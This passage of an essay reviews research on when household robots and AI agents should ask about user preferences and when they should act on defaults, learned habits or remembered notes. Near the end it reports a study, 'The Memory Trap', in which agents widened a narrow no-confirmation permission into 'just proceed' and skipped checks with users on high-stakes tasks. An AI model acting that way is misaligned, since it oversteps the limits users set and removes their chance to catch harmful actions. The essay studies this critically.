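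High rigidity doesn't imply agreement between households either. Every family might have a fixed hook for its keys, but in a different part of each house. The keys would then have a high rigidity score, but a robot that had just arrived wouldn't know where to put them.

### How far people agree about amounts

Research on robot pouring mostly takes the amount as given. The robot in *Explainable Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Robotic Drink Pouring* (2021) normally fills a container to 90%, and *Pouring by Feel* (2023) describes an earlier system that always pours 100 ml. Under a 90% rule, the serving depends on the size of the glass and not on the user's thirst, so a 300 ml glass gets 270 ml and a 500 ml glass gets 450 ml.

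People differ considerably in what they consider a normal serving. In *Portion Size Norms of Discretionary Foods and Eating Settings*, a survey of 295 people, the middle two-thirds of answers (the 17th to 83rd percentiles) for a normal portion at home ran from 266 to 414 ml for a sugary drink and from 146 to 259 g for pizza. For an ordinary drink, choosing the amount is a bigger problem than pouring it accurately, because the 148 ml spread is about four times the average pouring error of 38 ml that *Pouring by Feel* reports for a system guided only by vision.

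But people accept a fairly wide range of portion sizes. In *Visual perceptions of portion size normality and intended food consumption*, 60 people were shown portions of different sizes, and a clear majority accepted anything from 70% to 120% of a reference portion as normal for pasta, and from 80% to 160% for curry. For amounts, p should therefore be the probability that the serving falls within the range this user accepts, which can be high even if few people would have chosen exactly that serving.

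Whether a robot should ask how strong to make someone's tea depends on whether one shade too light or too dark counts as a mistake. *Should milk go in a cup of tea first or last?* (Smith 2018) reports a YouGov poll in which British tea drinkers chose their preferred strength from eight shades. The most popular shade got 47%, the next milkier one 14% and the next darker one 19%. A robot that always made the most popular shade would be exactly right for fewer than half of these people but within one shade for 80%.

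In a Dutch trial included in the review *Impact of Portion Control Tools on Portion Size Awareness, Choice and Intake*, 123 adults put 27% less sugar in their tea when the spoon was half the size. The effect was weaker among those with a strong habit of adding a fixed amount. So some users want an exact quantity and others are guided by the spoon, and a robot can't tell from a survey average which kind of person has asked for tea.

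People may not approve of the usual amount, either. In *Differences between the normal and perceived appropriate portion sizes of discretionary foods*, participants' normal portions of all 15 snacks, fast foods and drinks were larger than those they considered appropriate. A robot that copied common practice would serve people slightly more than they think they should have.

### Reading the convention from the room

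A robot can often tell where an object belongs better by looking around the home than by relying on a survey. If eight plates are already in one cupboard, the ninth almost certainly belongs there too. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) generalized this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. People have been acting in a home long before the robot arrives, so the home's state already reflects much of what they want.

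Their method reasons backwards from that state, s₀. The robot considers many possible sets of preferences, θ. For each, it works out how a person with those preferences might have behaved up to now, and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in s₀. It then adopts the preferences that make the observed state most likely:

θ* = the θ that maximizes P(s₀ | θ).

In one example, Alice asks the robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken this one already while walking around the room. The robot infers that she cares and goes around the vase. It has no such evidence about whether she minds people walking on the carpet, which would look the same either way.

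The method can also find tasks the user would like done. When the robot saw apples in a basket near some apple trees, it inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and kept picking. Two other methods, which only penalized changes to the room, protected the vase but left the apples on the trees.

A similar calculation shows why the plates are good evidence. If people put eight plates away at random among three cupboards, all eight would end up together only once in 2,187 times. People carry plates in stacks, which makes the evidence weaker, but even three stacks put away at random would end up together only one time in nine. Looking in the cupboards therefore helps the one household in twenty that keeps its plates somewhere unusual, even if the robot has never met the residents and remembers nothing about them.

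Shah and colleagues tested the method only in small simulated rooms, and they assumed that the robot knew how the world changes and which features might matter. They also built a room in which the method fails. The vase there stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked through it. An empty windowsill poses the same problem, because the owner may want it clear or may never have had anything to put there. A robot also can't learn how full people like their glasses from the cupboard where they keep them, though it can learn where the glasses go.

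### When a default is better than a choice

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem in pensions, insurance and privacy settings. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2012) compares giving everyone the same default with making each person choose. He argues that which is better depends largely on the burden of making decisions and the harm from errors, which correspond to c and L.

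Sunstein thinks a common default is better when the matter is confusing and unfamiliar, when people would rather not choose, and when they don't differ in relevant ways. He thinks active choice is better when the matter is familiar, people want to choose, their situations differ, and whoever sets the default lacks information. *Affording Choice*, a review of his work in the New Rambler Review, illustrates the contrast with navigation and music. Nearly everyone wants the quickest route, but no single choice of music would satisfy nearly everyone.

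These criteria favour asking wherever users differ and care, because people know their own kitchens well and can easily say, for example, how they like their tea. But they may not want to answer every time. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein points out that insisting on a choice can be paternalistic when someone would prefer not to make one. He also found that most people rejected "predictive shopping", which relies on data about their past choices, in favour of choosing for themselves. For varied populations, he prefers an accurate default for each person, which a robot could base on the user's habits.

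Sunstein also notes that defaults tend to persist even when people are free to change them. About 12% of Germans consented to organ donation, compared with 99.9% of Austrians, because Austria presumed consent and Germany did not. His explanations include inertia and the impression that somebody sensible recommended the default. A user might likewise put up with the robot's choice of cupboard for years without liking it. If the manufacturer took the lack of complaints as agreement, it would overestimate p. If its robots used the same default in a million kitchens, the manufacturer might create the convention it thought it was following.

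### Whose convention it is

A convention describes a group, so the robot has to decide which group its user belongs to. In the YouGov poll, 79% of Britons put the milk in their tea last and 20% put it in first. Only 4% of those aged 18 to 24 put it in first, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. If getting this wrong were as bad as misplacing a mug, a robot serving the younger group could add the milk last without asking, while one serving the older group should ask. A robot using the national figure should also ask, though almost no one in the younger group would need the question.

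Conventions differ between countries too. In a survey reported in CHOICE's *what makes the perfect cup of tea*, 8% of Australian tea drinkers said they put the milk in first, although the other answers included not taking milk. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that AmbiK reflects English-language kitchens and may not suit other cuisines.

Cultural differences also undermine the argument from omission, which assumes that users with unusual wishes will mention them. Someone who grew up with a different convention may not realize that their wish is unusual, and so has no reason to mention it. For such users, s in the formula above is close to zero, and silence adds almost nothing to p. If the robot still assumes that most dissenters speak up, it will treat these users' silence as confirmation of a default that is wrong for them.

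The majority answers to a set of questions also don't combine to describe a typical person. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) defines a person's common sense as how much they agree with the majority about a range of statements, and the 2,046 people in the study varied widely on this measure. Someone can share most of a community's conventions and still break several that affect how they tidy up in the evening.

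### Whether a model's confidence tracks agreement

A robot can't survey people before each chore, so designers usually use a language model's confidence in place of the share of people who would agree. But a model might be 99% confident about the ceramic mug because recipes and catalogues often mention ceramic mugs, even if half of all users would choose glass. The choice of model also matters, since the same study of common sense found that 35 language models also varied widely in how much they agreed with people.

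Ivanova and colleagues tested several ways of turning confidence into a decision, including KnowNo, a method from 2023. In KnowNo, a language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability, which is compared with a cutoff set by conformal prediction. Researchers use commands with known answers to find a cutoff such that the actions above it include the right one in a chosen share of cases, which was 80% in this test. The robot acts if only one action passes the cutoff and asks if several do.

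The methods should have kept more options for an ambiguous command than for its complete counterpart. The best combination, which used Llama-3-8B, did so in 44% of pairs, and the best result with GPT-4 was 20%. KnowNo never asked when it used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because those models gave nearly all the probability to their first choice. With Llama-3-8B, it asked about roughly half the commands of every type, including complete ones. A method that judged confidence by how consistently the model repeated an answer asked about almost every command when it used Llama-2-7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

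The problem still occurs in more recent work. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, studied a robot arm whose control software proposes ten movements. A second program predicts the result of each, and a model that handles images and text describes the results in words. The model then chooses the movement that best fits the command, or "none of the above". The researchers found that such models were overconfident when the command was ambiguous.

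Their remedy begins by asking the model what the user might mean. For each possible intent, the model estimates how likely it is and how well each option would satisfy it. The robot then combines the estimates:

P(option | command) = the sum over intents of P(option | intent) × P(intent | command).

In one example, the command was "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements led to the right-hand hole. When asked only to choose, the model strongly favoured that hole. When it first listed the possible intents, it gave some probability to the user being left-handed, and therefore to "none of the above". The researchers then applied conformal prediction, using 80 examples and a target of 85%.

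In one task, the robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, labelled clean and dirty. Choosing among movements without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for clear commands but only 15 for ambiguous ones such as "move the cup to a bin". Adding calibration and clarifying questions raised the rate for ambiguous commands by another 15 points, or three more successes in 20 trials. Having the model reason step by step before rating the options worked less well, and often made the robot ask about nearly everything.

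Sampling a model repeatedly isn't a reliable substitute for calibration. Derner notes that ten samples are often unanimous, which shows that the model is consistent but not that people would agree with it. All unanimous votes for "clear" also get the same calibrated probability, so if that probability is below the threshold for acting, the robot never acts. This happened with two of the six model configurations when CATWAY relied on votes alone. Adding the graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk avoided the problem.

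Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if new commands resemble the ones used for calibration, and Derner points out that it doesn't carry over to a new domain. This limitation matters particularly for conventions. A robot calibrated in British kitchens could lose its 85% success rate in Japanese ones without any change in its reported confidence. To correct this, the manufacturer would need to know what people in the new homes want, and it would probably find that they disagree about fruit, medicines and packaged food.

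## The view that knowledge of the user should decide

On this view, a robot should act when it knows what its user wants and ask when it doesn't, however much other people differ. For example, households may disagree about where fruit belongs, but each may keep it in its own usual place every day. A robot relying on a survey of these households would have reason to ask where to put the fruit, but one that had worked in one of them for a week would already know.

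Very little knowledge of the user can be enough for the robot to act without asking. Suppose half of all users usually drink coffee from a glass mug and half from a ceramic one, and each person takes their usual mug 19 times out of 20. Before the robot has met the user, p is 0.5 for either mug, so it should ask. Once it has seen the user make one cup of coffee in a glass mug, the probability that they will want glass next time is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. If bringing the wrong mug is as bad as misplacing one, the threshold is 0.875, so the robot can now bring a glass mug without asking.

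In *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks*, Iyer, Pal and colleagues (2023) built a robot that carries misplaced objects from room to room and tested it with the preferences of two people sampled from a dataset. One wanted the mug on the kitchen counter and the other wanted it on the living-room table, so no single default could have suited both.

### Learning from people with similar tastes

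A robot can learn about a new user partly from other people. Online shops recommend products this way, using a technique called collaborative filtering. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) applied it to kitchen shelves in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*. They asked 1,284 people whether they would keep pairs of groceries, such as coffee and honey, on the same shelf. Each person rated about 30 of the 179 pairs as no (0), maybe (0.5) or yes (1).

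The method predicts user j's answer about pair i as

r = μ + b_i + b_j + s_i · t_j.

Here μ is the average of all answers. The term b_i is high for pairs that most people keep together, such as pasta and rice, and b_j is high for users who tend to group things. The last term captures individual taste. It multiplies the three numbers in s_i by the matching numbers in t_j and adds the results, so users with similar lists t_j get similar predictions. Once the method has fitted these numbers to the survey, the robot needs only four more for a new user, b_j and the three in t_j. It then divides the groceries among the shelves, separating as few well-matched pairs as possible.

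The robot can estimate the four numbers by looking at the user's shelves, counting two items on the same shelf as a yes and two on different shelves as a no. It can also ask the user. To ask fewer questions, it sorts the pairs into groups that people tend to treat alike and asks about one pair from each group. After eight answers, its predictions had an F-score of 0.6, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, compared with 0.45 for using the average answer for everybody. When Abdo and colleagues chose the questions at random, the method needed about 12 answers to do as well. They also tested a real robot, which looked at 15 objects on somebody's shelves and then put away two more, choosing the right shelf 82% of the time.

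These results are more than a decade old and better methods now exist, but the survey answers are still informative. About 29% of them were "maybe", so people often had no firm preference for the robot to discover. One person's preferences can also conflict. Someone may want the pasta beside both the rice and the tomato sauce, but not want the rice beside the sauce. Abdo and colleagues had 16 people rate every pair of 11 objects, then showed each person a layout based on their ratings. Only five accepted it unchanged, and on average people moved two objects. So even a user who answers every question may not get the shelves they want.

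### Turning examples into rules

Language models allow a robot to generalize from one person's examples without surveying other people. In 2023, Wu, Antonova and colleagues, in *TidyBot*, gave a version of GPT-3 a few example placements, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The model summarized these as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet. It then used the rule to decide where to put things the user hadn't mentioned, such as a beige shirt.

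Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 written scenarios, giving the model two example objects for each shelf, drawer or other place. The model put 91.2% of new objects in the right place, compared with 45.6% when it had no examples and relied on common sense. Choosing at random would have given roughly 30%. The improvement from the examples would be enough for a robot to put a mug away instead of asking about it. But the researchers wrote the scenarios to cover many different ways of sorting, so the test probably understates how well common sense would work in an average home.

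Writing the rule down made the model more accurate. When it went straight from the examples to the new objects, its accuracy fell to 78.5%, and its choices were often sensible but not what the user wanted. When a person wrote the summaries, accuracy rose to 97.5%. A real robot using the same approach put away 85% of 240 objects correctly. The model chose the right place for every object that the cameras located, so the failures came from seeing and handling objects. The robot could also learn how to put things away, such as tossing socks into a basket but setting shirts down.

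### A short interview

Examples show what a user did but not always why. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which interviews the user instead. It starts with typical requests and the possible responses to each, but not the user's choices. A language model looks for differences between the responses that might matter to the user, such as whether a drink is hot or cold. It asks about one difference at a time until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit, then writes a numbered list of rules. One participant's list included "Always serve drinks cold".

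CLIPR then monitors how often its choices are right. If accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, the model checks whether a rule is missing or wrong and may ask the user another question. It adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR with 30 people aged 18 to 30, asking each of them up to five questions at the start. CLIPR then chose what the participant wanted in 84% of kitchen situations similar to those used for the interview, compared with 69.5% for a method that kept the whole conversation instead of turning it into rules. In less familiar situations, including some outside the kitchen, the results were close, at 87.3% and 85.3%. Nearly all participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. Five questions at a quarter of a minute each take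 little more than a minute, which is not much time if the rules last for months.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

A user may want a ceramic mug for coffee and a glass for iced tea, or help with the cooking only on weekdays. In *Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots*, Pineda, Hernández and colleagues (2020) stored such preferences as conditional defaults. Each default has a condition, a conclusion and a priority number, with lower numbers taking precedence. For example, if the user is tired and back from work, the default conclusion is that he is in the living room.

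The robot settles conflicts between stored facts and defaults by two principles. A statement about an individual overrides one about its class, so the robot can know that birds fly and that penguins don't. If two conditional defaults apply, the robot uses the one with the higher priority. For example, to find the noodles, it first tries the place where it last saw them, then the food shelf, then the snack shelf.

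In a demonstration in a mock home, the robot first asked a man named Luis whether he preferred malt drink or cola, and noodles or biscuits. Later he asked for "something to drink and biscuits". The robot filled in the malt drink from memory, but pointed out that he liked noodles better than biscuits and asked whether he still wanted biscuits. He switched to noodles. When the robot found them on the snack shelf instead of the food shelf, it asked whether that should be their new place.

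The malt drink is a good example of a learned default, since Luis had not said which drink he wanted. The question about biscuits is harder to justify. He had asked for biscuits by name, and his usual preference for noodles makes it more likely that he meant it, because he was departing from habit. A robot should use stored preferences to fill gaps in a command, not to question what the user has already specified. Asking about the noodles' new place was more sensible, because they might have been put on the snack shelf by accident. Pineda and colleagues presented only demonstrations, so there is no evidence of how users would react to either question over several months.

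### Tasks that people want to keep

A request such as "Help me with breakfast" doesn't specify how to do each step or which steps the user wants to do personally. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five people aged 65 to 85, who each considered between 74 and 85 household tasks. For each task, they said whether the robot should do it now, do it later, remind them to do it, or leave it alone. They also gave reasons and exceptions.

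The participants' answers had little in common. Agreement between pairs averaged 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. One person trusted the robot to follow a recipe and mix cake batter, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it themselves. One wanted the robot to water the plants on weekdays but preferred a reminder at weekends, when they had time to do it. Another was happy for the robot to put the pots away, but not while that person was asleep. No convention would predict these answers, though each makes sense for the person who gave it.

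Patel and Chernova's system, TAACo, tries to learn the reasons behind a user's answers. GPT-4 first rates each part of a task on concepts such as how fragile an object is or how mundane a chore is. A small neural network then learns from the answers which concepts matter to that user. For instance, if someone wants to mix cake batter themselves because they are particular about food, the network can infer that they may also want to make their own smoothie.

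After 40 answers, TAACo predicted the preferred response for 71% of new tasks. GPT-4 alone, given the same answers and reasons, predicted it for about 61%, and a system of explicit rules did so for 46%. When the researchers left the participants' reasons out of TAACo's training, its accuracy fell to 64%. So a robot that has already interrupted someone with a question may do well to ask the reason for their answer, since the reason can apply to tasks that the answer doesn't cover.

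In 9% of cases, TAACo would have done something that the person wanted to do themselves or didn't want done. Most of its other mistakes left a task undone. Doing too little is usually the safer error, but acting wrongly 9% of the time is far too often when the task is turning on the stove, which one participant had forbidden as a fire hazard. A robot that knows its user this well can rely on that knowledge to decide whether to water the plants or leave them to the user, but its decision about the stove should still depend on risk.

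### What an answer is worth later

If the robot remembers an answer, that answer becomes more useful each time the robot applies it. How much more useful depends on whether the user would have corrected a wrong default anyway.

The earlier figures for a mug were p = 0.9, L = 2 minutes and c = 0.25 minutes. If the robot will put the mug away ten times and the user wants it in the same place each time, the default is either right on all ten occasions or wrong on all ten. If the user never corrects a wrong default, acting on it loses 0.1 × 2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average. Asking once takes 0.25 minutes, so the robot should ask. If the user always corrects the first mistake and the robot remembers the correction, acting loses only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 minutes on average, so the robot should act.

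Most users probably fall between these extremes. If the user corrects each mistake with probability r, and the robot will use the default N times, acting costs on average

(1 − p)L × (1 − (1 − r)^N)/r.

The second factor is how many mistakes a robot with a wrong default can be expected to make before someone corrects it.

| Chance that the user corrects a mistake | Average cost of acting over ten uses, in minutes | Cheaper course |
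|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | Ask |
| 20% | 0.89 | Ask |
| 50% | 0.40 | Ask |
| 80% | 0.25 | Either |
| Always | 0.20 | Act |

The robot should rely on the user to correct its mistakes only if the user does so at least four times out of five. It should ask people who quietly move the mug themselves, even though they may seem the easiest to please.

A robot that considered each evening separately would never ask, because acting is slightly better than asking on any one evening. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, studied this problem in web agents, which are programs that book flights, shop and schedule meetings for a user. In their example, knowing which seat a traveller likes improves each booking by 0.05, and asking carries a penalty of 0.15. Asking is not worthwhile for a single booking, but over four bookings the gain is 0.20, which exceeds the penalty.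 They value a question by adding up its expected benefit over all future tasks and subtracting the penalty once.

The idea that an agent should consider future tasks when deciding whether to ask was tested on simulated users, each with 27 attributes such as a preferred seat or a hotel budget. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the unknown preferences worth asking about were ones that no single task would justify a question about. An agent that looked ahead learned 80% of these, compared with 5% for an agent that considered only the current task. But among the users who had such preferences, looking ahead raised net utility, the value of the results minus a penalty for the questions, by only about 2%.

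Over ten tasks, an agent that asked about every unknown attribute did worse than one that never asked, with a net utility of 4.92 compared with 6.29. The agent that looked ahead scored 6.76. Nearly three quarters of the attributes the first agent asked about made no difference to any of the tasks. A robot that interviewed a new owner about the whole house would also risk asking many questions that don't affect its work.

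Wang and colleagues also calculated an ideal policy with access to the users' hidden preferences and all their future tasks. It asked about fewer than half of the preferences that were worth asking about only if they came up repeatedly, and it never asked before the first task that needed the answer. The policy postponed a question whenever waiting had no disadvantage, so the result shows that asking early was unnecessary, but not that it does harm. A household robot can likewise wait to ask about the mug until it is first holding it.

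These results don't transfer directly to a home. The web agents learned about their users only from answers, never from corrections, which is the case most favourable to asking. A user who sees a household robot open the wrong cupboard can often correct it on the spot.

### New users and guests

Abdo and colleagues measured how quickly their predictions got worse as the robot had less information about a new user. When told where 16 of a person's 17 groceries belonged, it put the last one on the wrong shelf 19% of the time. When told about only seven, it misplaced 41% of the other ten. With five, it would have done better to use the survey average and ignore the person's own choices. TAACo likewise did no better than GPT-4 until it had more than a few answers to learn from.

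People find the task hard too. Abdo and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to finish arranging a stranger's shelves. Most volunteers chose the right shelves when two objects were left over, but they misplaced between a quarter and a third of the objects when there were four to twelve. A robot should therefore start from conventions and give more weight to what it has learned about the user as the evidence grows. Defenders of this view can accept that, since conventions also indicate what the user probably wants.

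Guests are a more lasting difficulty because they may leave before the robot has learned their preferences. This doesn't matter for some commands, since a guest who says "put the plates away" almost certainly wants them where the household keeps them. But a guest who asks for tea wants it the way they drink it, and the robot can't infer that from the host's habits. The robot has to recognize both who is speaking and whose preference the command concerns. If it gets either wrong, its knowledge of the host will make it confident in the wrong choice.

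When a guest will have only one cup, the robot can't use the answer again, so it should ask only if getting that cup right is worth the time the question takes, which it often is. In the British poll, the most popular strength of tea suited 47% of drinkers exactly. If the question takes a quarter of a minute, the robot should ask when the wrong strength would bother the guest at least as much as losing about half a minute.

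Residents can also disagree with each other. If one hangs the scissors on a hook and the other keeps them in a drawer, a robot that learns from the state of the kitchen will see both arrangements and can't tell whose it is copying. If it asks one resident, it learns only what that resident prefers.

### When a few examples mislead

A few examples usually fit more than one rule. The four garments in Wu and colleagues' example fit both sorting by colour and keeping all socks in the drawer. The model sorted by colour and put a pair of black socks in the closet. A person who keeps socks together would then have to move every dark pair back to the drawer. The robot could have found out which rule the person follows by asking where black socks go, because the two rules give different answers. Asking about white socks again would not have helped, because both rules put them in the drawer.

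Wu and colleagues report two common faults in the model's summaries. Sometimes the model only listed the example objects, which gave no guidance about new ones. At other times it merged two places, turning "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers".

Newer models haven't removed the problem. Hyk and Saisubramanian repeated the TidyBot method with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on three sets of household choices. They gave each set one invented user with fixed preferences.

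| Choices | Nothing known about the user | Rules from examples (TidyBot's method) | Rules from an interview (CLIPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks from AmbiK | 50.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Places for objects from Housekeep | 28.0% | 35.5% | 47.8% |
| Fetching a favourite item | 30.8% | 31.0% | 67.1% |

Ten or eleven examples helped in the kitchen but were almost useless for fetching. The invented user in the fetching task had a complete ranking within each of ten categories, such as Coke above Pepsi above Sprite. Eleven examples give about one per category, and the robot can't tell from one choice of Coke over Pepsi where Sprite belongs. An interviewer can ask for the ranking. Wu and colleagues' own test, by contrast, included two examples for every possible place. Even with an interview, the robot chose correctly less than half the time on the Housekeep placements, so it would still need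 to ask about most objects.

Interviews can also produce wrong rules. One participant told CLIPR to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the system recorded that it should avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. Someone who finishes lunch at 12:30 would then go without coffee for an hour and a half longer than necessary. The error is small, but it would recur every day. Because a wrong rule about socks affects the whole laundry basket rather than one sock, the robot should be more willing to confirm a rule than a single placement.

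A user can at least read and correct a rule written in plain language. CLIPR's check on revisions also helps. When Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers, the system accepted only 8 of 33 proposed changes. But the check assumes that the user judges every decision and names the right choice whenever the robot gets it wrong. Few people would do that for each plate. The system also assumes that preferences stay the same.

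### What the robot has to observe

To learn habits, a robot has to watch people at home or question them about how they live. Even looking at shelves can reveal medicines or a lot of wine. To follow preferences that depend on the situation, the robot has to keep track of more. The participants' exceptions in Patel and Chernova's study depended on whether the user was asleep or in a rush and whether there were guests, and Pineda and colleagues' robot recorded that Luis had had a bad day.

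Some of this information can stay in the home. Patel and Chernova train TAACo on one user's data alone, which the owner can store and process locally. Collaborative filtering depends on data from many people, but the manufacturer could collect those data once from volunteers. A new user's robot would then only need to work out its four numbers, which took an ordinary laptop 10 to 20 milliseconds in 2015, and it could do so without sending the manufacturer anything about the user's shelves.

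Local storage doesn't protect people from others in the same house. A robot that asks "the usual?" in front of a visitor may reveal a medicine or a drinking habit, and a teenager may not want a parent to read the robot's list of rules. Wang and colleagues recommend that users be able to see, edit and delete what an agent has stored, and that the agent get consent before asking. In a shared home, designers would also have to decide which residents may see or delete each entry.

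Wang and colleagues also penalize questions that require the user to disclose sensitive information. In the household formula, this would make c larger for a question about medicines than for one about mugs. Watching should carry a similar penalty, which is easy to overlook because watching doesn't interrupt anyone. If a designer counts only the user's time, a robot that films the kitchen all day will seem less burdensome than one that asks five questions. A question lets the user see what information the robot would collect and decline to give it. People have less chance to refuse observation, particularly guests, who may not realize that the robot is learning from them.

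## Whether remembered preferences stay reliable

A robot that knows its user well asks fewer questions, so it has fewer chances to discover that its knowledge is out of date. It decides whether to act by comparing p with 1 − c/L, but it has only its own estimate of p. On its first morning in a new home, that estimate is low, so the robot can recognize its uncertainty and ask. Months later, the estimate may be high and wrong. If the user has switched from coffee to tea, a robot that is 99% sure the user wants coffee will make it without asking.

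*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a language-model agent designed to deal with both kinds of error. It keeps written notes on each user. If a command is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks a question before acting and stores the answer. Otherwise it acts on its notes. If the user then corrects the result, it adds a note or rewrites an old one. These updates help it cope with preference drift, a change in what the user wants after the robot has learned it.

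In the researchers' example, a robot asks Kate for her favourite drink on the first day and learns that it is Coke. On the second day it brings her Coke, but she is sleepy and says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, based on its notes, but Kate now wants coffee. Her two corrections call for different changes to the notes. The robot should record tea as an exception for when she is sleepy and keep Coke for the rest of the time. After the second correction, it should replace tea with coffee. If it had replaced Coke with tea on the second day, it would have started bringing Kate tea even when she wasn't sleepy.

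### Why a robot needs both questions and corrections

Liang and colleagues prove two propositions about how mistakes accumulate. The first concerns a robot that never asks because its notes always look complete, and a user whose preferences change at least once. If the robot ignores corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to time. If it updates its notes after the first mistake that follows each change, it makes at most one mistake per change, however long it stays in the home.

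Suppose the user switches from coffee to tea on one evening of the year, with every evening equally likely. A robot that ignores corrections sees the same kitchen and hears the same command before and after the switch, so it can only follow a fixed schedule. The best schedule is coffee for the first half of the year and tea for the second. On average, this schedule is wrong on a quarter of the evenings, or about 91, while a robot that learns from corrections is wrong once.

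In the second proposition, preferences stay the same, but a fixed share of commands remains ambiguous even with everything the robot knows. A robot that never asks makes mistakes in proportion to the number of ambiguous commands. If each question has m possible answers, and any answer cuts the chance of a mistake to 1/m of what it was, then k questions cut it to 1/m^k of its original value. Asking two questions with four possible answers each about every ambiguous command would leave at most 12.5 expected mistakes in 200 such commands.

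Both propositions are slightly weaker than they sound. The first rules out only a robot that waits to ask until its notes look incomplete, since one that asked again from time to time could discover a change without being corrected. The second is only about commands that remain ambiguous, and a robot that remembers corrections will have fewer of these over time. Asking therefore helps most while the user is still making new kinds of request.

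Both proofs also assume an ideal user, who answers truthfully and responds to every mistake with a correction that identifies the right action. A user who says "Not there" doesn't tell the robot where the mug belongs, and one who silently moves the mug gives no correction. If only half of all mistakes led to a useful correction, the robot would make two mistakes per change on average, which is still far fewer than 91. How often people correct a robot depends partly on how much trouble it is.

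### An experiment with changing preferences

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on 40 users simulated by a language model. The tasks were written descriptions of fetching an object or putting one away, with several possible actions to choose from. Each user had deliberately unusual preferences with many exceptions. For instance, a user named Alex normally drank black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated.

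The experiment had four phases, with 30 tasks per user in each. In the first, the agent learned the users' preferences. In the second, it had to apply them to new tasks without asking or receiving corrections. In the third, the researchers inverted the preferences, so that a drowsy Alex now wanted an energy drink, and repeated the learning tasks. In the fourth, they tested the agent again on new tasks.

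| Feedback available while learning | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no memory. Its notes looked certain, so it had almost stopped asking. A better language model did not solve this problem. With GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, the agent that used both kinds of feedback reached 78.8% after the change, but the agent that only asked questions stayed at 35.1%.

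The inversion makes old notes look more harmful than they usually would be, because it turns nearly every one into bad advice. In a second test, which involved online shopping, the researchers reshuffled preferences at random. The agent that only asked questions improved from 34.4% to 56.0%, but the one with both kinds of feedback reached 70.3%. Most people change a few habits at a time, so the second test is probably closer to what happens in a home.

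In the household tasks, agents that could ask questions as well as receive corrections had almost the same final score as agents that only received corrections. But they made far fewer mistakes on their first attempts, a difference that a user would notice.

### Preferences applied in the wrong context

PAHF's tasks made context easy to recognize because the command mentioned that the user was drowsy or cold. If Kate only asked for a drink, a note about tea would be useless unless the robot could tell that she was sleepy. Even when the context is clear, a memory system may fail to record it.

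In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in software assistants. They simulated four users, based on television characters, over 99 sessions each. The users had preferences about how the assistant should deal with them, including when it should ask and when it should act alone. Some of these preferences differed between work and personal life. The most successful memory system kept a running text file that the assistant read in full. With it, the assistant chose correctly both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for an assistant with no memory.

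But the same file made the assistant worse at telling contexts apart. Where a user's work and personal preferences differed, the assistant got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without any memory. In 26.9% of these pairs, it carried a preference from one context into the other. One user had asked it to handle personal tasks one at a time, and the file recorded this as a general rule, which the assistant then followed for work tasks too. When the researchers supplied the correct preference directly, the models chose it almost every time, so the errors came mainly from what the memory recorded and passed on.

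A permission can also become broader when an agent remembers it. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told AI agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents wrote notes about this for later sessions, and 93% of the 599 notes were broader than the instruction. In one, the agent wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions and that it should "just proceed".

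The researchers then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks in which looking at the surroundings would reveal a reason to check with the user. Without notes, the agents almost always checked. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without checking in 79% of everyday tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 58%, even though the original permission had concerned only coding. The researchers designed these tasks to bring out harmful behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often a household robot would fail. They do show that agents can apply a reasonable request far too broadly. If a user says "Stop asking me about mugs", the robot should infer that questions about mugs bother the user more than it had assumed, not that shredding the wrong letter would do less harm.

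Language models may also apply remembered preferences too readily. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) reports that models could often distinguish preferences that fitted the situation from those that didn't, but tended to apply both. Just telling a model that it would have to produce an answer strengthened this tendency. A robot might therefore work better if it decides whether a preference applies before it plans the task.

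### Suggestions that turn into preferences

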